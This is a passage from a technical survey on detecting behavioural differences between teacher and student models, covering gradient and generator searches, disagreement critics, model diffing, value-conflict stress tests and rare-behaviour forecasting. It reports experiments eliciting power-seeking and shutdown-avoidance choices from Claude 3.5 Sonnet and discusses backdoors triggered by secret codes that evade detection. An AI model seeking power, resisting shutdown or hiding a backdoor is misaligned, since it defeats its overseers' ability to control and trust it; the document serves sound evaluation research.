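The method can distinguish models that score almost the same on an ordinary test. VGG16BN and ResNet34 have nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (73.4% and 73.3%), but VGG16BN did better in the competition. It even ranked above ResNet101, which is four points more accurate on ImageNet.

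Searching a large pool of prompts helps find rare situations. A situation that makes up one prompt in a million should occur about ten times among 10 million unlabelled prompts, and the developer doesn't have to know in advance what it is. But if the models also differ on 0.1% of ordinary prompts, those ten cases are mixed in with 10,000 others, and the developer will see them only if $d$ ranks them near the top. The confidence filter could also remove them, since a student may well have low confidence on a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

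Running a large teacher on every prompt takes a lot of compute. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) found that a model can learn to predict which inputs several image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, will represent differently. A developer could use a similar predictor to run the teacher on only some prompts, although it might miss kinds of disagreement absent from its training data.

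### Following the gradient from an ordinary input

A pool contains only inputs that somebody has collected. Gradient search makes new ones. *DeepXplore* (2017) describes a tool that starts from an input on which all the tested models give the same answer $c$, then changes the input until one of them gives a different answer. With only a teacher and a student, it increases

$$T_c(x) - \lambda\, S_c(x)$$

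where $T_c$ and $S_c$ are the probabilities that the two models give to $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to changing the student's answer. Ordinary training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and each step moves the input in the direction that raises this quantity fastest.

Constraints keep the modified inputs realistic. For images, the tool can make the whole picture lighter or darker, or cover parts of it with small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, but it can't remove entries or change the code.

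Two models can agree on nearly every ordinary input and still disagree on slightly altered versions of most of them. In one experiment, the tool compared three small networks for reading handwriting. All were between 98.3% and 99.0% accurate, so any two agreed on at least 96.9% of ordinary test digits. By changing only the brightness of 2,000 test digits, the tool found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each network. For three ImageNet classifiers, it found at least 1,969 from 2,000 photographs.

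The number of inputs found is a poor measure of the number of separate faults, because tiny changes to one input produce many more that expose the same fault. To find more varied inputs, the tool also rewards those that activate units no earlier input has activated. In one run on handwritten digits, this raised the average distance between the inputs found and their starting images from 238 to 283, but reduced the number of inputs found from 871 to 776.

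Gradient search also takes small steps from a known input, so it can stop at a small peak in disagreement and miss a much larger one elsewhere. It needs a slope to follow, too. If the bank's teacher approves any transfer that includes a secret code, adding one correct character may barely change its output, so the search has nothing to guide it towards the full code. Text adds another difficulty because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly.

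### Why free searches find strange inputs

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, removed the ordinary starting point and began from random noise. They wanted images that one model confidently puts in class $a$ and another in class $b$. For a teacher and student, their score is

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_T(a|x),\; 1-p_T(b|x),\; p_S(b|x),\; 1-p_S(a|x)\,\}$$

The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if each model assigns a high probability to its own class and a low probability to the other model's class. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

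They compared nine models that read handwritten digits. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the resulting images usually looked meaningless to people, even when one network was confident that the image was a 3 and the other that it was a 7. This was true even of a network that had also been trained on images without digits. When one of the models classified digits by learning what images of each digit look like, the result was almost always a recognizable digit, and people read it the same way that model did.

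A simple case helps explain the strange images. *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* (2021) connects large differences between teacher and student with directions that the training data do not cover. Suppose both models are linear, with $T(x) = w_T \cdot x$ and $S(x) = w_S \cdot x$, and the student matches the teacher exactly on training inputs that all lie in one plane through the origin. Then

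$$(w_T - w_S)\cdot x = 0$$

for every training input, so the vector $w_T - w_S$ is at right angles to the plane. It is also the gradient of $T(x) - S(x)$, the direction in which the difference grows fastest. An unconstrained search therefore moves straight away from everything in the training data.

Some of these directions are meaningless patterns of pixels. Others are sensible combinations that the training data happened to lack, such as a small amount without confirmation. A developer who discarded every input that looked unlike the training data would lose the bank's most important find.

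Golan and colleagues' search may also fail, and it cannot find an input that both models misclassify in the same way. It needs much more computation when there are many classes, because ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of target classes for each pair of models, while the 1,000 classes of ImageNet give 999,000.

### Searching through an image generator

A more recent version searches only among images that people can recognize. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used BigGAN, a network that turns lists of numbers into pictures. They searched over 130 numbers that control the picture, including two that set the mix of the target classes, rather than changing pixels directly. In each round they tried 22 candidates and moved towards the ones that did best. This requires the models' output probabilities but not their weights,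 so it would also work on a model available only through an online interface.

They compared four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two Transformers, using eight classes. For each of the six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of classes, they looked for three images on which each model preferred its own target class to the other's. Eight runs per combination produced 991 of the 1,008 images, and extra runs produced the rest. So for every pair of models and every pair of classes, they found images on which the models disagreed in each direction.

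Sixty people then chose between the two target classes for these images. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time, so most of the images resembled one of the two classes to people. The four classifiers matched individual answers 49% to 51% of the time on the images designed to split them from another model. Their scores had to average about 50%, because a person can agree with only one of the two models that an image splits. Testing 17 other classifiers that were not used to make the images gives a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

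The same kind of search can target internal activations. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six face-processing models on random sets of faces and on sets optimized to make the models disagree about which faces are alike. On the optimized sets, every layer of each model arranged the faces clearly differently from every layer of the other models. A developer who has only a high similarity score on ordinary inputs could search in this way for inputs that lower it.

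### Training a generator against the student

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, made the search part of distillation itself. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images. It learns to make images on which teacher and student differ, while the student learns to match the teacher on those images:

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(T(G(z)) \,\|\, S(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

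In each round, the generator takes one step to increase the divergence and the student takes ten to reduce it. As the student improves on one kind of image, the generator has to produce another. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) uses nearly the same method but replaces the divergence with the absolute difference between the outputs.

Micaelli and Storkey trained their students without any real images. On photographs of house numbers, one student still reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for a student distilled on all 73,000 real training images. On the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, a student reached 83.7% and its larger teacher 94.7%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 11% of test images, even though the student was trained throughout on inputs found by searching for disagreements.

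The generator helped much more near the student's decision boundaries, the places where a small change in the input changes its answer. Micaelli and Storkey took real test images that teacher and student classified alike and altered each one in 100 steps to push the student towards another class. At every step they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the new class. The table shows the average gap, where 0 is a perfect match:

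| Images | Student distilled on real images | Student trained with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Alterations that changed the answer of the student distilled on real images often left the teacher's answer unchanged. On images of house numbers, this student was more accurate than the other student but matched the teacher less closely near the decision boundaries. The test somewhat favours the other student, which had probably trained on similar alterations produced by the generator.

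Most of the generator's images were unnatural, and after about a tenth of the training they were mainly fine patterns with little meaning to people. *Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021) explains that such abnormal images help cover the space of possible inputs, but that the method generates data inefficiently. The method also needs access to the teacher's weights, because the generator learns from gradients that pass through the teacher.

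### Training a rival model

These methods all compare the student with its teacher on particular inputs. One can also search for a model that matches the student on known data but behaves as differently as possible elsewhere. If even that model differs little from the student, any model that matches the student on the known data will also behave similarly elsewhere.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, developed this idea to estimate how often a classifier $h$ will be wrong on a new kind of data for which they have inputs but no correct answers. They train a rival $h'$, which they call a critic, to maximize

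$$\Delta(h,h') = \epsilon_{\text{new}}(h,h') - \epsilon_{\text{known}}(h,h')$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Their bound is

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on known data} + \Delta(h,h')$$

plus an allowance for sampling error. It rests on one assumption, that the true answers do not produce a larger $\Delta$ than the critic does. The reasoning is that the critic was trained to disagree with $h$, whereas nobody chose the truth for that purpose.

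The algebra also works if we replace $h$ with a student and the true answers with its teacher's answers. A developer who can run the teacher on the new inputs doesn't need this bound, because they can compare the two sets of answers directly. The critic is more useful for showing how much the student's training data left undetermined. Suppose the known data are the bank's original requests and the new data are small unconfirmed and large confirmed transfers. A critic that checks confirmation agrees with the student on all the known requests and disagrees on all the new ones, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound allows 100% disagreement. The student's actual disagreement with the teacher is also 100%, because the teacher follows the critic's rule.

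Disagreement rates change in jumps, so gradient descent can't maximize them directly. Rosenfeld and Garg use a smooth substitute. If $y$ is the answer that $h$ gives, $s_c$ is the critic's score for answer $c$ and there are $K$ possible answers, the loss on new data is

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\Big(s_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \ne y} s_c\Big)\Big)$$

which falls as the critic's score for $y$ drops below its average score for the other answers. On known data, an ordinary classification loss trains the critic to agree.

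They tested the bound on 11 collections of images. With most training methods, it held in every case when the critic could use the classifier's activations, and in 98.9% of cases when it could use only the output scores. The bound was conservative, differing from the true error by an average of 28 percentage points with activations and 15 with output scores alone. Four earlier methods were off by only 7 to 11 points on average, but they underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases.

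The bound was less reliable for classifiers trained to represent known and new data similarly, holding in only 75% of cases when the critics used output scores. These critics are linear functions of the tested model's activations or scores, so they can't use a distinction that the model has discarded. In the earlier example of activations, a layer of the bank's student contained a transfer's amount but not whether the transfer was confirmed. A critic that reads only that layer gives the same output for a small unconfirmed transfer as for a small confirmed one. The largest possible $\Delta$ is 0, and the bound implies perfect agreement on requests where teacher and student always disagree. A critic that used the teacher's activations would not have this problem.

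Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that a critic can minimize the training loss perfectly and still miss the largest disagreement. Suppose there are ten possible answers and some input is 1.5 times as common in the new data as in the known data. Disagreeing there would raise $\Delta$, but the combined loss is lowest when the critic agrees. Marchant and colleagues designed a loss without this flaw, and it found a larger disagreement than the existing ones in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. A critic that misses larger disagreements gives a bound that is too low, so the flaw affects safety as well as precision. *ODD* (2025) modifies the method for cases where known and new data overlap, but Marchant and colleagues show that its loss has the same flaw.

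An exact search is possible for simple classifiers, but nothing comparable exists for large neural networks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) searches all classifiers of a given form that are nearly as accurate as a baseline for the one whose predictions conflict with the baseline's most often. Even if the solver stops early, it returns an upper limit on the number of conflicts, so here a failed search is evidence that disagreement is limited.

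### A committee of students

A developer can run the teacher on fewer prompts by first training several students on the same teacher outputs, with different seeds, and running them all on a pool of new prompts. Wherever the students give different answers, at least one of them must differ from the teacher. The developer then runs the teacher on only those prompts and adds its answers to the training data. This saves a lot of compute if the teacher takes much more compute to run than the students.

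The committee misses any error that all the students share. Suppose five students answer a yes-or-no question, and a share $q$ of all possible student runs gives the teacher's answer. The probability that the five are not unanimous is

$$1 - q^5 - (1-q)^5$$

| Share of student runs that match the teacher | Chance that five students disagree among themselves |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 30% | 83% |
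| 10% | 41% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0% | 0% |

Below 50%, the committee becomes less likely to reveal a problem as the students become more likely to be wrong. In the bank's case, if the shared bias leads all five students to check the amount, they all pay the 40-dollar unconfirmed transfer. The developer sees no disagreement, so never asks the teacher. The strong shared bias that makes the reply from similar learning attractive also hides the students' errors when their default differs from the teacher's rule.

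Shared errors of this kind are common. All 100 copies of BERT misjudged nearly all the passive sentences, so any committee drawn from them would have flagged few of those sentences. Including students of different designs only partly helps. Wang and colleagues note that VGG16BN and ResNet34 made the same mistake on 3,149 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a collection that tends to mislead many classifiers in the same way.

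A developer could also train the students to differ. Marchant and colleagues describe D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on unlabelled data of another kind. One such student might learn to check confirmation, and the developer would then ask the teacher about requests on which that student disagreed with the others. But the unlabelled data must include requests on which the two rules differ.

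### Retraining on what the search finds

Once a search finds a disagreement, the developer can add the input and the teacher's answer to the student's training data. The answer should be the teacher's answer to the *altered* input, because a small change can reverse the right answer, as removing the confirmation from a transfer does. Standard training on altered images assumes that the right answer stays the same. *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* points out that a teacher can supply the correct label for any such input.

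Training the student on an input the search finds may correct only part of its error. If the developer adds the 40-dollar transfer to the training data, the student can no longer use its old rule based on the amount alone. But it could learn to refuse transfers of exactly 40 dollars, or all transfers below 50, and still pay an unconfirmed transfer of 300. Adding unconfirmed transfers of many sizes, along with large confirmed ones, would rule out most of these alternatives. To choose those examples, the developer has to work out what general error the 40-dollar transfer illustrates.

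Classifiers can still disagree after adversarial training, in which a gradient search repeatedly alters the training images to cause mistakes and the model learns the correct answers. Reznik and colleagues compared four classifiers trained this way, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 4/255 of its range. The training gave the models considerable protection against changes of this size, and they classified 42% to 62% of images correctly under a strong attack. But the search through BigGAN, which was not limited to small changes to real photographs, found disagreements for every pair of classes.

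If a developer repeats the original search after retraining and finds no disagreements, the student may have learned only to handle the kinds of inputs that search tends to produce. A better check is to keep some kinds of disagreement out of the retraining data, test whether the student now matches the teacher on them, and then run a different type of search.

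## Finding behavioural differences between language models

Most of the searches described so far compared image classifiers, which always give the same answer for the same picture. A language model usually samples its answer token by token, so the wording changes from run to run. If we asked a teacher and its student each question once and counted every difference in wording, they would disagree on almost everything, and so would the teacher and an exact copy of itself. To count as a real disagreement, the difference between the two models has to be larger than the differences between repeated runs of each model.

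### Correcting for self-variation

We sample several answers to a prompt $x$ from each model and choose a measure $k(y,y')$ of how similar two answers are, from 0 to 1. The statistic is the average similarity within each model minus the similarity between the models:

$$D(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,k(y_T,y_T') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y_S,y_S')\Big) - \mathbb{E}\,k(y_T,y_S)$$

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses twice this quantity, averaged over prompts. The result is zero on average if each answer has the same probability under both models.

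Suppose we ask each of the bank's models ten times about the 40-dollar unconfirmed transfer, and let $k$ be 1 if two answers make the same decision and 0 otherwise. Here are two invented results:

| Teacher refuses | Student refuses | Two teacher answers match | Two student answers match | Teacher and student answers match | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 80% | 53% | 34% | 0.33 |
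| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 44% | 44% | 50% | −0.06 |

In the second row, answers from different models differ half the time, but two answers from the same model differ just as often, so there is no sign of a real disagreement. To check whether the 0.33 in the first row could be chance, we can shuffle the 20 answers into two new groups of ten many times and recompute $D$ each time. About 2% of shuffles give a value at least as large. That is fairly strong evidence of a difference on one prompt, but a developer who tests 1,000 prompts could get up to 20 such results by chance, and so needs a stricter threshold or a second test.

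Self-variation also has to be measured for each prompt and each model. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) warns against estimating it from a score averaged over a whole test set, because that average varies less as the test gets longer, so the same two models could look alike on a short test and different on a long one. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, ran every model three times in each condition. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. By the paper's rule, a gap of about half a point between two single runs is meaningful if both vary as little as Astra's, but the gap must be nearly seven points if both vary as much as Kimi's.

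The choice of $k$ determines what counts as a difference. Gao and colleagues mostly compared answers by checking whether the same token or character appeared at each position. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as a hidden watermark or weights stored at lower precision. It could also distinguish almost any two of 13 language models. A test this sensitive to wording will nearly always detect a difference between a teacher and a student with a different architecture, but it doesn't show whether they would ever make different decisions.

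### Turning differences into hypotheses

Model diffing aims to describe *how* two models differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that use only the models' outputs. They gave both models in each pair the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and took one answer per prompt from each model.

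In the first method, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. The researchers replace the models' names with a neutral label, so that "A is longer" and "B is longer" count as similar, and then cluster the descriptions. A language model summarizes each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers", which is assigned to the model that it fits in the majority of the cluster's descriptions. The researchers drop clusters in which that majority is below 65%. This gives some protection against self-variation even with one answer per prompt, because random differences should go in both directions about equally often.

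The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A separate language model processes all the answers, and the autoencoder identifies features that occur much more often with one model's answers than with the other's. A language model then turns those features into hypotheses about how the two models differ.

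Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge model saw both answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis was about, and chose the answer that fitted it better or neither. If the judge chose the expected model $n_+$ times and the other model $n_-$ times over $n$ prompts, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

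The table gives some results for the first method. One pair was a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and the other was two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:

| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| The Gemini preview uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
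| The Gemini preview uses clear headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

Harmful advice was the most important difference but also one of the rarest, appearing on only 17 of the 500 prompts. A developer who ranked hypotheses by frequency would have read about answer length before harmful advice.

Overall, the two methods did about equally well on accuracy and frequency, but the language-model method described behaviour at a more useful level. For example, it reported that the Gemini preview used tables to organize information, whereas the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Direct counts confirmed the change, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

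Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) add stricter control of false positives in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They generate one hypothesis for each group of related prompts, test it on prompts held back from that group, and set the threshold so that at most about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false. In one comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an average of 108 out of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values. The distilled model was more likely to describe itself as an AI without goals of its own and to favour human supervision. Pope and colleagues suggest that these tendencies may have come from the teacher along with its reasoning. Measuring how closely the student matches its teacher would require using the same method to compare those two models directly.

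A developer with access to token probabilities can look for differences that sampled text seldom shows. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that small shifts in these probabilities can reveal what fine-tuning changed, even on text unrelated to the changed behaviour. This fits the evidence that soft labels carry more of a hidden trait than hard labels do. But Kempf and colleagues mainly found formatting differences when they examined the tokens on which two models disagreed most.

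### Prompts that force a choice between values

Ordinary conversations seldom require a model to give up one value for another, so a developer may have to write prompts that do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used language models to write them. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real use, and asked for a request that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also made versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one scenario, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs.

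Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each scenario, a language model described seven possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and Zhang and colleagues used these to score the real ones. With $r_i^v$ for model $i$'s score on value $v$, the disagreement among a set of models $M$ is

$$D(x,M) = \max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i\in M}\big)$$

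where SD is the standard deviation. A value of 1.5 or more means that at least two models are three or more points apart, which is enough to go from strong support for a value to neutrality.

Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 (73%) produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 (23%) produced substantial divergence across most of the models. The first figure could reflect little disagreement between most pairs, because 12 models make 66 pairs. If only one pair disagreed in each of those scenarios, the average pair would disagree on 1.1% of the full set. The second figure is better evidence that the models' priorities often differ.

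These scenarios were designed to divide models, so the percentages don't estimate disagreement in everyday use. Each model has only one score per value in each scenario, so the counts also include some variation in a model's own responses and some scoring errors. But this noise can't easily explain the consistent patterns between developers. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often, OpenAI's models expressed efficiency more often, and Gemini and Grok expressed emotional depth more often. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models from different developers did not differ clearly.

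The value conflicts give little evidence that frontier models from different companies agree on values, even though these models often make the same mistakes on questions with a correct answer. Models from the same developer can also disagree. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 21,953 scenarios on which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least three points apart, and 9,245 for Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of the Claude difference came from a separate filter on Opus that blocks some biology questions, rather than from the model's own dispositions.

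Written rules may leave open how a model should resolve a conflict. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether five OpenAI models complied with it. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five. All five complied in 76% of randomly chosen scenarios but in only 18% of those on which they strongly disagreed. The judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses, often because they read the rules differently. A successor trained on the same specification could therefore resolve such conflicts differently from its predecessor.

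A developer could give these scenarios to a teacher and student, sample each model several times, and apply the self-variation correction to the scores. Agreement would still show only that the models write similar replies. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a model's priorities depend on how researchers elicit them, and it tests the same conflicts in formats ranging from a one-token answer to a long task with tools.

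### Behaviour too rare to sample

A behaviour can be rare because few prompts call for it, or because even the right prompt produces it only occasionally. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address both by estimating an elicitation probability $p_i$ for each prompt, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ prompts is

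$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

As with rare situations, a small test can easily miss a behaviour that is almost certain to appear in wide use.

Usually a few prompts carry most of the risk, and a small test may not include them. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts that it does include. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for large $n$

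$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx \alpha \log n + \beta$$

The researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test. If one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has at least 1%, then $-\log Q$ falls by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold. The formula then predicts about 5% for one prompt in 10,000, 13% for one in 100,000 and 26% for one in a million.

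In one experiment, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where none of the tested prompts had made the misaligned choice the more likely one. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead to such a choice were typically off by a factor of about 11.

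A developer could use the same method to forecast disagreement, by defining the behaviour as a decision the student makes but its teacher almost never makes. But the forecast works only if the probability rises gradually towards the rare cases. If a backdoor leaves the probability near zero on every prompt without the exact code, the ten highest values will not reveal it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source.

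In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour in stages. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, search for similar prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top 10%, five stages reach an event with a probability of $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. They tested the method only on very long answers and repetitive ones, which have a natural scale of severity. The probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use.

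OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simpler way to estimate how often a behaviour would occur in real use. The company takes real past conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and checks the results. According to The Decoder, this method correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. A developer could give the same conversations to a teacher and its student. However, Eshra and colleagues note that the method loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), calls tasks with tools the hardest case, because researchers may have to rebuild the changing state of outside systems. A model is also most likely to have a chance to act unobserved in these tasks.

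### Comparing features across designs

Internal features might reveal a difference before anyone finds a prompt that triggers it. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once, describing both models' activations on the same text with one list of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply one to models with different architectures. They divided the features in advance into a shared set $C$, a set $A$ for the first model and a set $B$ for the second:

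$$x_1 \approx \sum_{i\in C} f_i u_i + \sum_{i\in A} f_i u_i, \qquad x_2 \approx \sum_{i\in C} f_i v_i + \sum_{i\in B} f_i v_i$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two models' activations, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its directions in each model. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features unique to one model, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations. Reserving space for unique features reduces this problem but produces more false positives.

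In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening either feature changed the answers of the model it came from as expected, but had almost no effect on the other model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the method found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known to look for this difference from the comparison model.

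Most of the supposedly unique features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method only as a first screen. It can also miss real differences. When they trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder with three seeds, the party-alignment feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. A feature that seems unique to Qwen may also stand for a concept that Llama represents in another form, with no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise advises treating such features as hypotheses to test.

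A feature that a crosscoder finds only in the teacher could suggest which disposition the student lacks, and so which prompts to write. But the feature has to be active somewhere in the crosscoder's training text, which in this case was ordinary web pages and conversations.

### When a search finds nothing

How much a failed search tells us depends on how likely it was to notice a difference. The earlier calculation for a clean test of $n$ random prompts assumed that the developer would notice every disagreement. If the method notices a difference only with probability $w$ when a prompt brings one out, the developer can be 95% confident that the share $r$ of prompts on which the models differ satisfies

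$$r < \frac{3}{nw}$$

approximately. With 1,000 prompts and perfect detection, the limit is 0.3%. If the method misses half the differences, it is 0.6%, and if it can't notice a certain kind of difference at all, there is no limit for that kind.

The developer can estimate $w$ by planting a known difference and checking whether the search finds it. Pope and colleagues did this by instructing a copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. Their method recovered the persona in every run, and 65% of the groups of prompts about *other* personas were enough to reveal it. These personas were broad, so the result is weak evidence of whether the search would find a rule that applies only under one condition. To test that, the bank's developers could make a copy of the teacher that pays small unconfirmed transfers and check whether their search distinguishes it from the original.

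A search can also find differences on one set of prompts and none on another. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values. About 10 of 50 passed on prompts that asked for completions about people and other subjects, and those hypotheses described vaguer and less accurate answers.

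Kempf and colleagues had a similar result with a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither of their methods found the assumption. They estimated that only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, the trained model and the original both made the assumption less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The methods were therefore right to find no difference on those prompts, but the trained model did make the assumption when the researchers asked it questions such as what to wear to a wedding.
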